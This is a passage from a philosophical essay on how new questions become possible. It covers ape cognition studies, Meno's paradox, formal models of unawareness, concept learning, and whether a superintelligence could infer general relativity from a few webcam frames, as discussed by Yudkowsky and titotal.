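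It is hard to test whether chimpanzees ever think about hidden causes, because we can't ask them for their reasons as we can with people. In *More rope tricks*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) gave expert tool-users familiar ropes to find out what they understood about how connected objects transfer force. They argue that more variants of such tasks will never settle the issue. An ape that succeeds might be reasoning about force, or it might have learned which visible arrangements of rope lead to which movements, and each new task tends to allow both explanations.

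### Whether the difference is one of degree or kind

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published a study of far more animals than the studies of Sarah or Lana had covered. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward after someone moved it, picking the larger of two quantities, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying someone else's solution or using a person's gesture to find something.

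On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children averaged about 74%, and the two ape species 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have special skills for learning from other people, rather than being better at everything, and that what they learn this way then improves the rest of their thinking.

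The tests favoured the children in one respect, because members of their own species did the demonstrating and pointing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also warns against treating one group of captive animals as typical. For example, chimpanzee groups differ from one another in social tolerance by more than some of the proposed differences between species. Even so, the result on the physical tests is hard to reconcile with Urban's staircase. If toddlers were simply a step above chimpanzees, they should have done better at finding rewards and choosing tools.

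Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. In their view, many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as the similarity between two cups, but only humans reason about relations between relations. The standard example is an analogy, in which A is to B as C is to D. They argue that this ability underlies the human understanding of hidden causes and of other minds. It would also explain the skyscraper example. Someone who has never seen a tower being built can still reason that a builder is to a tower as a weaver is to a basket, even though the two pairs look nothing alike.

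Researchers test for relations between relations with a matching task. An animal sees a sample pair, say two identical cups, and has to choose between another identical pair, such as two shoes, and a mismatched pair, such as a cork and a spoon. No object in the correct answer appears in the sample. Only the relation is the same:

AA goes with BB, not with CD

AB goes with CD, not with EE

Christie and Gentner (2014) report that pigeons generally fail this task and that rhesus monkeys failed it even after experience with "same" and "different". Chimpanzees have passed in as few as 32 trials, but only after training with symbols. For years the only chimpanzee known to have passed was Sarah, who had language training, so language seemed to explain her success. *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) then reported tests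 of three chimpanzees with no language training that had worked with tokens, including tokens for numbers. The experimenters did not reward correct matches more than incorrect ones, so the animals could not learn the right answers from the rewards. All three matched relations as well as Sarah had.

Thompson and colleagues credit experience with arbitrary tokens that consistently stand for abstract relations. Suppose an animal has learned to put down a red triangle (a made-up example) for any identical pair. Two cups might then bring the triangle to mind, and so might two shoes. Instead of comparing one relation with another, the animal would only have to notice that a triangle matches a triangle, which is the kind of match chimpanzees can make without any tokens.

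If that is right, a symbol allowed these animals to have a thought that other chimpanzees apparently don't have, without any inherited change in their brains. This is a small-scale version of a question that can't be asked until the asker has the right concept. People supplied the token, but the animals could then use it on pairs they had never seen. The Premacks took a more modest view of their own work with Sarah, writing that teaching an animal language is largely a matter of "mapping out the conceptual structures the animal already possesses". In that case, the token would only make an existing concept easier to use.

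There is also evidence that tokens are not strictly necessary. Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* reports that Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the matching task to 29 baboons with no language training. Six of them learned it after many thousands of trials. Perhaps such thoughts are possible without symbols but much easier to reach with them.

Penn and his colleagues were not convinced that success at this task showed reasoning about relations at all. An animal could pass by comparing how varied each pair looks. Variety has a standard measure, entropy, which depends on the share p of the items that are of each type:

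H = −Σ p log₂ p

In an identical pair, every item is of one type, so p = 1 and H = 0. In a mismatched pair, each type makes up half of the items, so H = ½ + ½ = 1. An animal that picked the pair with the same H as the sample would be right every time without any idea of "same" as a relation. But it isn't obvious why training with the tokens should help an animal see how varied a pair is. Penn and colleagues could say that the training merely taught the animals to attend to this variety.

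Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, reject the idea of a break between human and animal intelligence. Researchers have proposed many abilities as the key to being human, including language, recursion, relational reasoning and an understanding of other minds. These cannot all be the one key, and apes have at least a little of most of them. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue instead that evolution increased how much information the human brain can store and how quickly it can pass information between systems such as memory, attention and learning.

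This theory has to explain how more of the same ability could produce what looks like a new one. The pattern ABAB is a simple example. An animal has to hold four items in mind to see that the pattern repeats. An animal that can hold only three sees ABA, which is also how ABAA begins, so it cannot tell the two apart. With two kinds of item, there are 2³ = 8 possible sequences of three and 2⁴ = 16 of four. One more place in memory is a small change, but it lets the animal learn a pattern that it could never have detected before.

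Cantlon and Piantadosi apply the same idea to social learning. They cite a puzzle box that opened in stages, where some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages from others, but only three- and four-year-old children went on to the third. So the gap that Herrmann and colleagues found on social tasks may have more to do with how much information those tasks involved than with their being social. Herrmann's results on physical tasks fit this explanation less well. A general increase in capacity should also help with tools and quantities, but toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on those tests. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that the tests were too easy to strain anyone's capacity, or that two-year-olds have not yet developed much of the human advantage, but someone would need to test this with harder physical tasks.

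Cantlon and Piantadosi also note that the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicts how well different species do on some general tests. But the count alone can't explain which species do science, since some whales may well have more of these neurons than we do. Cantlon and Piantadosi put more weight on how densely the neurons are packed, which would also explain why crows, with small but dense brains, do about as well as apes on many tasks.

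A later paper, *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, adds archaeological evidence to the dispute. It analyses sequences of marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Europe and finds that producing them took roughly as much information capacity as producing the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing. If so, people had the capacity for something like writing more than 30,000 years before they had writing. That fits the view that capacity was necessary, but it also shows that capacity does little until people develop the symbols and habits to use it.

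In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) call the subject poorly understood. According to the encyclopedia, they also raise the possibility that every human ability exists in some other species and only the combination is unique to humans. If so, asking which single ability a chimpanzee lacks would be misleading. The encyclopedia also says that a difference of degree in one ability can produce a difference of kind in another, which seems right. So Penn and colleagues could be right about what apes fail to do, while Cantlon and Piantadosi are right about why they fail.

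### Whether an ape could infer a builder

None of these experiments tests the skyscraper example directly. To do that, researchers would have to show an ape a finished object and find out whether it expected someone to have made it. The test need not involve language. In 2010 George Newman and colleagues reported that twelve-month-old babies already expect agents, but not inanimate objects, to put a disorderly arrangement in order. Newman's team judged this partly from how long the babies looked at each scene, and researchers can measure where an ape looks too.

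A skyscraper would be a poor object for the test, because chimpanzees build nothing like it and construction takes years. They do build nests of branches to sleep in, usually a new one every night. If a chimpanzee found fresh nests in an unfamiliar part of the forest and began acting as if strangers were nearby, it might be treating the nests as things other chimpanzees had made. It might also just have smelled the strangers, so the experimenters would have to make the nests themselves. An ape that passed could presumably infer that a nest had a maker and still mistake a skyscraper for a hill, much as Urban says. The skyscraper would then be an example of missing knowledge as well as missing ability.

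The first premise of the analogy was that humans can ask questions that chimpanzees cannot, and that more thinking time would not help the chimpanzees. There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that apes don't ask why something happened or who did it. Apes look for facts they are missing, and one asked for a name, but none of the trained apes is recorded here as asking either of those questions, though Sarah and the others had years to do so, with patient teachers. The claim that they can't ask them is an inference, and Holbo warns against concluding that primates are unable to do something merely because nobody has shown that they can.

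The second premise, that human minds have abilities that chimpanzee minds lack, also survives in some form, since all these researchers think that the differences between animals and us are not only due to upbringing. But their disagreement affects the next step of the argument, from apes to AI. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, a machine with far more capacity than a brain might have thoughts that are new in kind, as the pattern ABAB is to an animal that could previously hold only three items in mind, and people might not be able to follow those thoughts even with pencil and paper. If Penn and colleagues are right, humans have already taken the step to reasoning about relations, and a defender of the analogy has to give some other reason to expect a further step. Vinding makes a similar point about language.

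The weakest premise is that no explanation could help the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees trained with tokens made comparisons that chimpanzees without such training generally fail to make. Nobody has taught an ape enough to wonder about the skyscraper, and it may well be impossible, but a suitable set of symbols still took these chimpanzees further than anyone would have guessed from watching them beforehand.

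## How a new question becomes possible

Tokens helped chimpanzees make new comparisons, and people also form new questions. Since at least Plato, philosophers have wondered how this is possible.

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates says that he does not know at all what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. University of Washington's *Plato's Theory of Recollection* (2017) gives the philosopher Roy Sorensen's version of the argument. In this version, you learn nothing by asking a question if you already know the answer, and if you don't know it, you can't recognise a correct answer even when someone gives it to you, so nobody learns anything by asking questions.

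The standard reply is that "knowing what you are looking for" can mean knowing the question or knowing the answer. Wabash Center's *A Puzzle about Definitions* therefore calls the argument an equivocation. When someone knocks at the door, for example, you know the question (who is it?) but not the answer, and you know how to find it.

Plato's reply was that the soul learned everything before birth, so what we call learning is recollection. As MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) explains, his evidence is a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates asks him for a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet, so its area must be 8 square feet. The boy tries sides of 4 feet, which gives 16, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. With some leading questions, Socrates gets him to see that the side they need is the diagonal of the original square, because its square is 2² + 2² = 8. The boy worked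 out a good deal for himself, but he was following a question that Socrates supplied.

So the standard reply helps only someone who already has a question. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) reports one commentator's view that the real difficulty comes from total ignorance, and that having some true beliefs is enough to escape it. Schlanger argues similarly in *Wanting to Know What Cannot Be Known* that to want to know something, you must be ignorant of it, know that you are, and be able to relate it to things you do know. A completely empty mind would therefore have no curiosity. If he is right, every new question has to start from something its asker already knows.

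### Whether answers use questions up

Immanuel Kant wrote in his *Prolegomena* (1783) that every answer we get from experience leads to a new question. Rescher calls this the principle of question propagation and explains that the answer to one question becomes the presupposition of another. Once physicists knew the mass of the electron, they could ask why a similar particle, the muon, is about 207 times heavier. Answers also remove questions. Physicists stopped asking how fast the Earth moves through the ether when they concluded that the ether does not exist. Scientists can therefore answer questions for centuries without reducing the number that remain.

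Some follow-up questions don't need a new idea. Someone who has counted the Collatz steps from 27 can then ask about 28. Kant's principle is a reason to expect that questions will not run out, but it doesn't explain how people come to ask new kinds of questions.

Morton, in The Philosophers' Magazine, asks whether a mind with greater thinking power would have fewer puzzles or more. He calls this "Lockhart's problem" after Michael Lockhart, who suggested it to him. Better thinkers could answer more questions, but they could also ask more. Perhaps the world is not much more complicated than it looks, and a slightly better mind could solve most of the problems that only it could formulate. Or perhaps such a mind would see further layers of complication and have no hope of explaining them. Morton thinks the answer depends on how complicated the world is compared with what brains can do, so abstract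 argument can't settle it, but he does not say what evidence would.

He thinks the ability to ask questions and the ability to answer them grow together because people often solve problems by learning to distinguish things they had confused. Physicists learned to distinguish force, momentum and kinetic energy, and later distinguished heat from temperature. Each distinction helped with old problems and let people ask new questions about each quantity separately.

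Morton also warns against treating a lack of puzzlement as a sign that the questions have run out. A week-old orphan puppy drinking from a vet's bottle does not wonder what is going on, because it can't tell a bottle from a teat. Some months later, the same puppy will search the grass for a ball it saw land there. Morton imagines physicists in the position of the week-old puppy. They explain dark matter by some new process, test the explanation successfully and stop worrying, although the true explanation requires distinctions they cannot draw.

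### A question as a way of dividing possibilities

Morton's idea is that asking depends on telling possibilities apart. A standard way to make this exact is to treat a question as a division of the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. Fritz and Lederman (2015) use this method in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* to describe what a person is attending to.

Suppose someone receives a wrapped book, an example I adapt here from de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. She can distinguish novels from poetry and paperbacks from hardbacks, so she has four possible situations in mind:

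paperback novel, hardback novel, paperback poetry, hardback poetry

"Is it a novel?" puts the first two situations in one group and the other two in another. "Exactly which sort of book is it?" gives each situation its own group. There is one way to put all four in a single group, seven ways to make two groups, six ways to make three and one way to make four:

1 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 15

The single group is trivial, since it asks nothing, which leaves 14 real questions.

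Now suppose she learns to distinguish first editions from later ones. Each of the four situations splits in two, so there are eight. To count the divisions of eight situations, pick one of them and choose how many of the other seven to leave out of its group. Then count the ways to divide the ones left out. Leaving out two, for example, gives 21 choices with two divisions each, or 42. Adding up the cases from none left out to all seven gives

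1 + 7 + 42 + 175 + 525 + 1,092 + 1,421 + 877 = 4,140

Fifteen of these are the old divisions, which do not depend on the edition. Each of the other 4,125 separates a first edition from a later one in at least one case.

Before she had the idea of an edition, she could not have reached any of those 4,125 by reasoning from the distinctions she had. If two paperback novels differed only in edition, every statement she could make about one was also true or false of the other. Denying such a statement, or joining two of them with "and" or "or", produced another statement that treated the novels alike. She had only 2⁴ = 16 different statements, and thinking a million times faster would have got her through them sooner without adding any.

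The count includes every question a distinction makes possible, including ones that aren't worth asking. Few people will ever need to know, for example, whether a book is either a hardback novel or a paperback of poems. The method also suits "which" and "whether" questions better than "why" questions, because it starts from a list of possible situations. And it assumes that she notices everything her distinctions allow her to say, which real people don't.

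Fritz and Lederman therefore distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes points out to Inspector Gregory that a dog did nothing in the night. Gregory already had the concepts he needed to ask about this, but he had not attended to it. Someone with no concept of a black hole, however, cannot yet ask about one. Gregory might also fail to process an extremely long sentence about the dog, even though he has every concept in it.

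### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists study missing possibilities partly because people can't write contracts about things they don't foresee. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. (The economist Oliver Hart had failed to foresee this about his own house.)

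A standard model lists the possible states of the world and specifies in which of them a person knows, or is unaware of, any given statement. Two assumptions make it standard. In every state, each statement is either true or false. And if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the person knows or is unaware of both or neither. Dekel and colleagues then set three conditions on unawareness:

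- A person who is unaware of a possibility does not know that it is the case, and does not know that he doesn't know.
- Nobody knows, of a particular possibility, that he is unaware of it.
- A person who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They prove that if the person also knows every trivial truth, such as that it will either rain or not, he is never unaware of anything. If instead he knows whatever follows from what he knows, then he knows nothing in any state where he is unaware of something. Suppose we require only that anyone aware of a possibility knows the obvious truths about it, such as that it is either the case or not. Even then, a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

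The proof for trivial truths is short. Suppose the man is unaware of the regulation. By the third condition, he is unaware of being unaware of it. By the first, he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of it. But by the second, nobody in his position knows that he is unaware of it, so "he does not know that he is unaware of it" is true in every state. In a standard model, that statement is equivalent to "it will either rain or not", which he knows. So he knows that statement too, which contradicts what followed from the first condition.

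Dekel and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the list of states, which has to serve as both the modeller's picture of the world and the man's, even though the man's picture should leave the regulation out. They suggest adding "subjective" states in which statements about the regulation are neither true nor false, and give a small example that satisfies their conditions without the contradiction.

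Fritz and Lederman defend the standard model by arguing that the three conditions need to hold only in states that represent the real situation, not in states used to describe someone's thinking. They construct a standard model in which the conditions hold in the real state and the person is still unaware of something. In another of their models, a person knows that she is unaware of something, but there is nothing in particular that she knows she is unaware of. We are in the same position with unasked questions. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also defends the standard model, but by revising the requirement about trivial truths.

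To keep this defence, Fritz and Lederman deny that a person who can conceive of "A and B" can always conceive of A. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are both true in no state, so a standard model treats them as the same. In the model, someone who has never heard of black holes can conceive of the second sentence because they can conceive of the first, but they still can't conceive of "there is a black hole". The denial is hard to accept if conceiving means having the concepts needed to ask a question, since nobody could ask about "A and B" without a concept of A.

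### Adding a possibility to the list

Other models replace the single list with many separate lists, some more detailed than others. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) do this in *Interactive Unawareness* so that several people can be unaware of different things. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use a similar idea to follow one person as her awareness grows, that is, as she comes to consider possibilities she had not considered before. They describe her by the basic statements she can take into account at a given time. When she adds a statement, the list of possibilities changes.

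Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy a flat. At first she considers only whether her rent will go up. Then she realises that her landlord might sell her flat, which she had not considered. They call this expansion. Later she hears that interest rates might rise, and splits the possibilities in which she buys into those with higher rates and those without. They call this refinement.

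De Canson argues that all awareness growth is refinement. Suppose the woman with the wrapped book has never heard of short stories. On de Canson's view, her list of possibilities already contained a "catch-all", that the book is something other than a novel or poetry, and learning about short stories divides that catch-all. Critics object that nobody could sensibly decide how probable the catch-all is, a problem the philosopher Wesley Salmon called its "utter intractability". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of all the other ways the world might be, but they allow a vaguer catch-all for people who suspect they have missed something.

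A catch-all lets the woman ask whether the book is something she hasn't thought of, but on either view she needs the new distinction to ask whether it is a collection of short stories.

Becoming aware of a new possibility can also change how likely the old ones seem. Some economists and philosophers hold that the ratios between a person's existing probabilities should stay the same when she becomes aware of something new. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. Suppose the woman thinks a novel is twice as likely as poetry because the parcel is thick. If she then learns that poetry also comes in thick anthologies, she should change that ratio. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests that she first revise what she considers possible and then, as a separate step, decide what to believe about it.

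These models describe what changes when someone gains a distinction, but they don't explain where the distinction comes from. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a person who suspects a gap can't fill it just by deciding to, though she can run experiments that are likely to expose it.

### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a concept they could not already express. He assumed that learning a concept means guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. Suppose an adult tells a child that some blocks are "toves" and others are not. The child guesses that toves are red squares, and further examples confirm it. But she needed the concepts of red and square to make this guess, so she has learned only a new name for something she could already think of. If no combination of her concepts picks out the toves, she can't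 make the right guess or confirm it.

Fodor concluded that any concept not built from simpler ones must be inborn, though it may take experience to bring it into use. He accepted that this included many concepts that look like recent inventions. On this view, Aristotle may have lacked only the experiences that would have brought the concept of an electron into use. Fodor's belief that every mind is bounded is consistent with this, since a creature could never think anything that its inborn concepts can't express.

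His argument resembles the one about the wrapped book. A person who combines and tests old distinctions gets only combinations of them. The psychologist Susan Carey accepts this, but in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she denies that all learning works this way. Her main example is how children learn number.

According to Carey, babies have two ways of keeping track of quantity. They can follow up to three or four objects individually, and they have a rough sense of larger amounts, which eventually lets them tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 9. Neither lets them represent exactly seven. At about two, many children can recite "one, two, three, four, five" much as they recite a nursery rhyme, but if someone asks for two toy fish, they hand over a random handful. Over the next year or more, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". They then grasp how counting works, often at around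 three and a half or four, and can hand over five, six or seven fish.

Carey thinks the number words a child recites start out as placeholders, which have an order but almost no meaning. The child notices that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one object, and extends this to the rest of the list. Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The child doesn't need to be able to think of exactly seven before learning the word for it.

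Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the pattern a child notices in small numbers could continue in more than one way. The list might start again after ten. To choose the right continuation, the child apparently needs some prior idea that each number is one more than the last and that the numbers never loop back. A follower of Fodor can also say that exact numbers can be defined in simpler terms. "There are exactly two fish" means that there is a fish, and another fish, and no others, and a longer sentence of the same kind defines seven. If children can already combine "another" and "no others" in this way, seven is not a new concept in Fodor's sense.

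But even if seven can be defined, that does not explain why children take so long to learn it and then learn several numbers almost together. Carey's explanation fits that pattern better than the idea that children already have the concept and only need its name. It is less clear whether she has shown that learning can produce a concept nobody could build from earlier ones. Her example shows that a person can learn a symbol before its meaning, so the word "electron" alone might have been a useful place for Aristotle to start.

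### Concepts that reasoning can reach

A concept that can be defined in terms of existing ones needs no new distinction. A prime, for example, is a whole number greater than one that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers. Anyone who understands multiplication can define primes and ask how many there are, even if nobody has done so before.

That doesn't make such concepts easy to find. With n yes-or-no distinctions there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and a definition can include or exclude each one. The number of definable yes-or-no concepts is therefore

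2^(2ⁿ)

Two yes-or-no distinctions can be combined to define 16 concepts, and three can define 256. Ten can define 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these concepts are useless, but nobody could check them all to find the good ones. A machine that searched faster than people, or had better judgement about where to look, might find valuable concepts that people have had the means to define for centuries. It could then explain them by giving their definitions, though people might need help to see why they are valuable.

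In 1900, the logician Alessandro Padoa described a test to show that a concept cannot be defined from a given set of others. The test is to find two possible situations that are alike in everything the old concepts can describe but differ in the new one. Two beams of light, for instance, can have the same colour, brightness and direction although only one is polarised, so polarisation cannot be defined in terms of those three properties.

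However, it matters which old concepts we start from. If you turn a slice of the mineral tourmaline in front of a polarised beam, the light that gets through brightens and dims, which doesn't happen with an unpolarised beam. Someone who can describe this can define "a beam that does that" using only familiar terms. Similarly, Aristotle could have defined "whatever makes rubbed amber attract straw" and asked whether other things had it too. This would have given him a placeholder for electric charge, like a toddler's word "seven". A reasoner can produce such a placeholder by reasoning, but can identify what it stands for only if their concepts are fine enough to tell the candidates apart.

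## Whether reasoning can find new questions without new evidence

Aristotle could have reasoned his way to a placeholder for electric charge only because people had seen rubbed amber attract straw. A much better mind might need less evidence to ask a new question about the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it would need very little.

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story with an argument attached. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards. Stars around the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one about every second, with the timing arranged so that the sequence looks regular only from Earth. Treating each change as a 1 or a 0, people record

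32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits

in about a month and a half. By studying which bits resemble their neighbours, they form the theory that the message is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat grid. A rival theory is that the grid is a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second picture arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. People then start working out the physics of a universe they have never visited.

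Yudkowsky claims more specifically that, in our own universe, a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", though perhaps one it thought less likely than Newton's mechanics. He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

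He does not claim that the machine would know that general relativity is true, or even think it more likely than Newton's theory. But the machine would not need to believe the theory to ask new questions, since anyone who has thought of general relativity can ask how far light bends near the Sun.

The story can't show that real minds would do as well, because Yudkowsky decided which theory would turn out right. Even in the story, the automaton theories survive ten years of study by brilliant people until the second picture arrives, and the third picture forces a major change to the physics. The characters think of their theories by reasoning but need more data to choose between them.

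### What three frames of video can show

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 to a stronger version of the claim. In this version, three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list, and a single frame of an apple with one of some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal accepts that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would invent the equations, much as mathematicians play with geometries in 57 dimensions, but thinks his wording suggests a deduction.

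titotal grants the machine a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the picture than points near its edge. Some markings also disappear at one side while new ones appear at the other. The machine could infer from this that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the apple's speed is changing. But later frames add less and less, and none of them shows that masses attract each other, which is the main idea of Newton's theory.

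To see why, take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law the force between them is

F = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the force between the apples by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. After ten seconds with no other forces, each apple would have moved about a billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. (titotal gives the width of one atom, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. On the webcam, the two apples would fall side by side. For a machine that doesn't know there is a planet underneath, this is evidence against masses attracting each other.

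The machine could suppose that an enormous mass lies out of view, but that mass would have to be about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. titotal suggests simpler theories, such as that the ground pulls equally on everything or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed a very heavy ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

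Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's would be even harder. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by about one part in a billion, so their predictions of the apple's position would differ by less than the width of an atom. titotal also reveals that the pictures of the apple and grass in the post are computer-generated, by software that includes neither theory of gravity, so a machine that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

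This convincingly answers the stronger claim, but it is less effective against the one Yudkowsky wrote. One of titotal's alternatives, the accelerating spaceship, even supports Yudkowsky. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the thought that someone in a closed room can't tell whether the room is standing on a planet or accelerating through space. A machine that seriously considered the spaceship would already have one of Einstein's main ideas, though it would still be far from his equations.

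### How much a given amount of data can settle

A string of n bits can take 2ⁿ different values. Whatever method a reasoner uses to get from data to a theory, n bits can therefore lead to at most 2ⁿ different theories. If N theories are equally likely beforehand, the chance of picking the right one is at most

2ⁿ ÷ N

In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that singling out one theory from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is roughly 134 million. A test that wrong theories pass only one time in a million provides about 20 bits, so about 100 wrong theories would still pass. He concludes that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence before the right equations could even occur to him, because finding a theory by intuition takes as much evidence as finding it by any other method.

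This seems to favour the people who stress evidence, but a webcam collects bits very quickly. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits of colour each contains

640 × 480 × 24 = 7,372,800 bits

and three frames contain about 22 million. The equations of general relativity, with definitions of all the symbols, would fit into far fewer. However, most of those 22 million bits repeat one another or have nothing to do with gravity. As titotal points out, even a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing in a dark room with the lens cap on.

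What matters is how differently two theories predict the data. The evidence for theory A over theory B, in bits, is

log₂ [P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)]

If both theories predict the same picture, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The three frames of the apple therefore give the machine practically no reason to prefer either Einstein's theory or Newton's. Yudkowsky accepts the principle, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is not correlated with.

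How seriously the machine takes general relativity then depends on how likely it thought the theory was before it saw the apple. Yudkowsky's ideal here is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. No real computer can carry it out in full. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than the program for "everything falls at the same rate", and both fit the frames equally well. General relativity then has

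2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

of its rival's weight. It is still on the list, but "under direct consideration" would be a generous description. If the difference were only ten bits, it would have about a thousandth of the weight, which is a better fit for Yudkowsky's words. Nobody knows the real difference, partly because it depends on the programming language.

This arithmetic doesn't limit which theories a mind can think of. With no data at all, a machine could list every possible program in order of length, and general relativity would eventually appear. The obstacle is time. A machine that had listed 10²⁷ programs a second since the Big Bang would by now have reached programs about 147 bits long, which is probably too short for general relativity. Listing a theory also isn't much of an achievement, since, as titotal says, a monkey at a typewriter could type out Newton's equations without deducing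 anything. To ask a useful new question, a mind has to notice which candidates deserve attention.

### Adam and the billiard balls

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reasoning alone can't tell us which candidates to prefer. His *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* distinguishes relations of ideas, such as Pythagoras's theorem, from matters of fact. We can discover relations of ideas by thought alone, and the theorem would hold even if there were no triangles in nature. We need experience to learn matters of fact, because we can always conceive of them being otherwise without contradiction. Hume imagines Adam, the first man, with perfect powers of reasoning from the start. Adam could see that water is clear and runs freely, but he could not have inferred from this that it would drown him.

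Hume makes the same point about one billiard ball rolling towards another. Both balls might stop, or the first might roll straight back or go off in some other direction. He says that a hundred different outcomes are conceivable, and that reasoning can't show why we should expect one rather than the others.

But someone could ask about each of those outcomes before seeing the balls meet. Adam could have wondered whether water would suffocate him, if he knew what suffocation was. So Hume mainly argues that we can't answer such questions without experience. He also says that pure reasoning could never even suggest the notion of an effect, which is hard to reconcile with the list he has just given. Perhaps he means that the ideas on the list, such as rest and direction, come from experience. If Adam had never been short of breath, he might lack the concept of suffocation.

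Yudkowsky's superintelligence prefers simple theories, and Hume would ask what justifies the preference. *Einstein's Speed*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives a partial answer by arguing that Einstein had learned from other laws of physics what such laws tend to be like. Einstein had already removed absolute speed from physics, since nobody in a closed room could measure it. He then tried to remove absolute acceleration in the same way. He was also struck that a body's resistance to being pushed is always proportional to its weight, so that heavy and light things fall at the same rate. This is a coincidence in Newton's theory but a necessity in Einstein's.

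Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein was "still data-driven". This largely agrees with Hume, because it means the preference came from experience. But much of that experience was of light and electricity, and Einstein used it to form a theory of gravity. A mind can therefore use old evidence about one subject to reach new questions about another.

The history is messier than Yudkowsky's account, in which Einstein made no mistakes that he needed further evidence to correct and used Mercury's orbit only to check his answer at the end. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight would bend near the Sun by only half the amount he later calculated. In 1913 he and Michele Besso used a draft of general relativity to calculate a small, unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. They got 18 arcseconds a century, but astronomers had measured about 43. Einstein still kept the draft for another two years. The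 final version, in November 1915, gave the right figure. He also relied on an old measurement by Loránd Eötvös, who by 1890 had checked to about one part in 20 million that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration.

Yudkowsky himself warns against drawing too much from Einstein's success. People remember whoever reached the truth first with the least evidence, and mostly forget those who tried the same thing and failed. A fairer test would be to train an AI only on texts from before 1911, then see whether it proposed general relativity and how many bad theories it also proposed.

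### Discoveries that began with reasoning

Non-Euclidean geometry was a new idea that needed almost no new evidence. Euclid assumed, in effect, that through a point not on a straight line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Mathematicians spent some two thousand years trying to prove this from his other assumptions. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai separately published geometries in which there is more than one such parallel and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. The new assumption used only terms Euclid had already used, so he could have stated it himself. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described a much wider family of curved spaces, some sixty years before Einstein used them in general relativity.

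Measurement mattered only for the separate question of whether the space we live in is non-Euclidean. Lobachevsky checked astronomers' measurements of the stars and detected no departure from Euclid's geometry.

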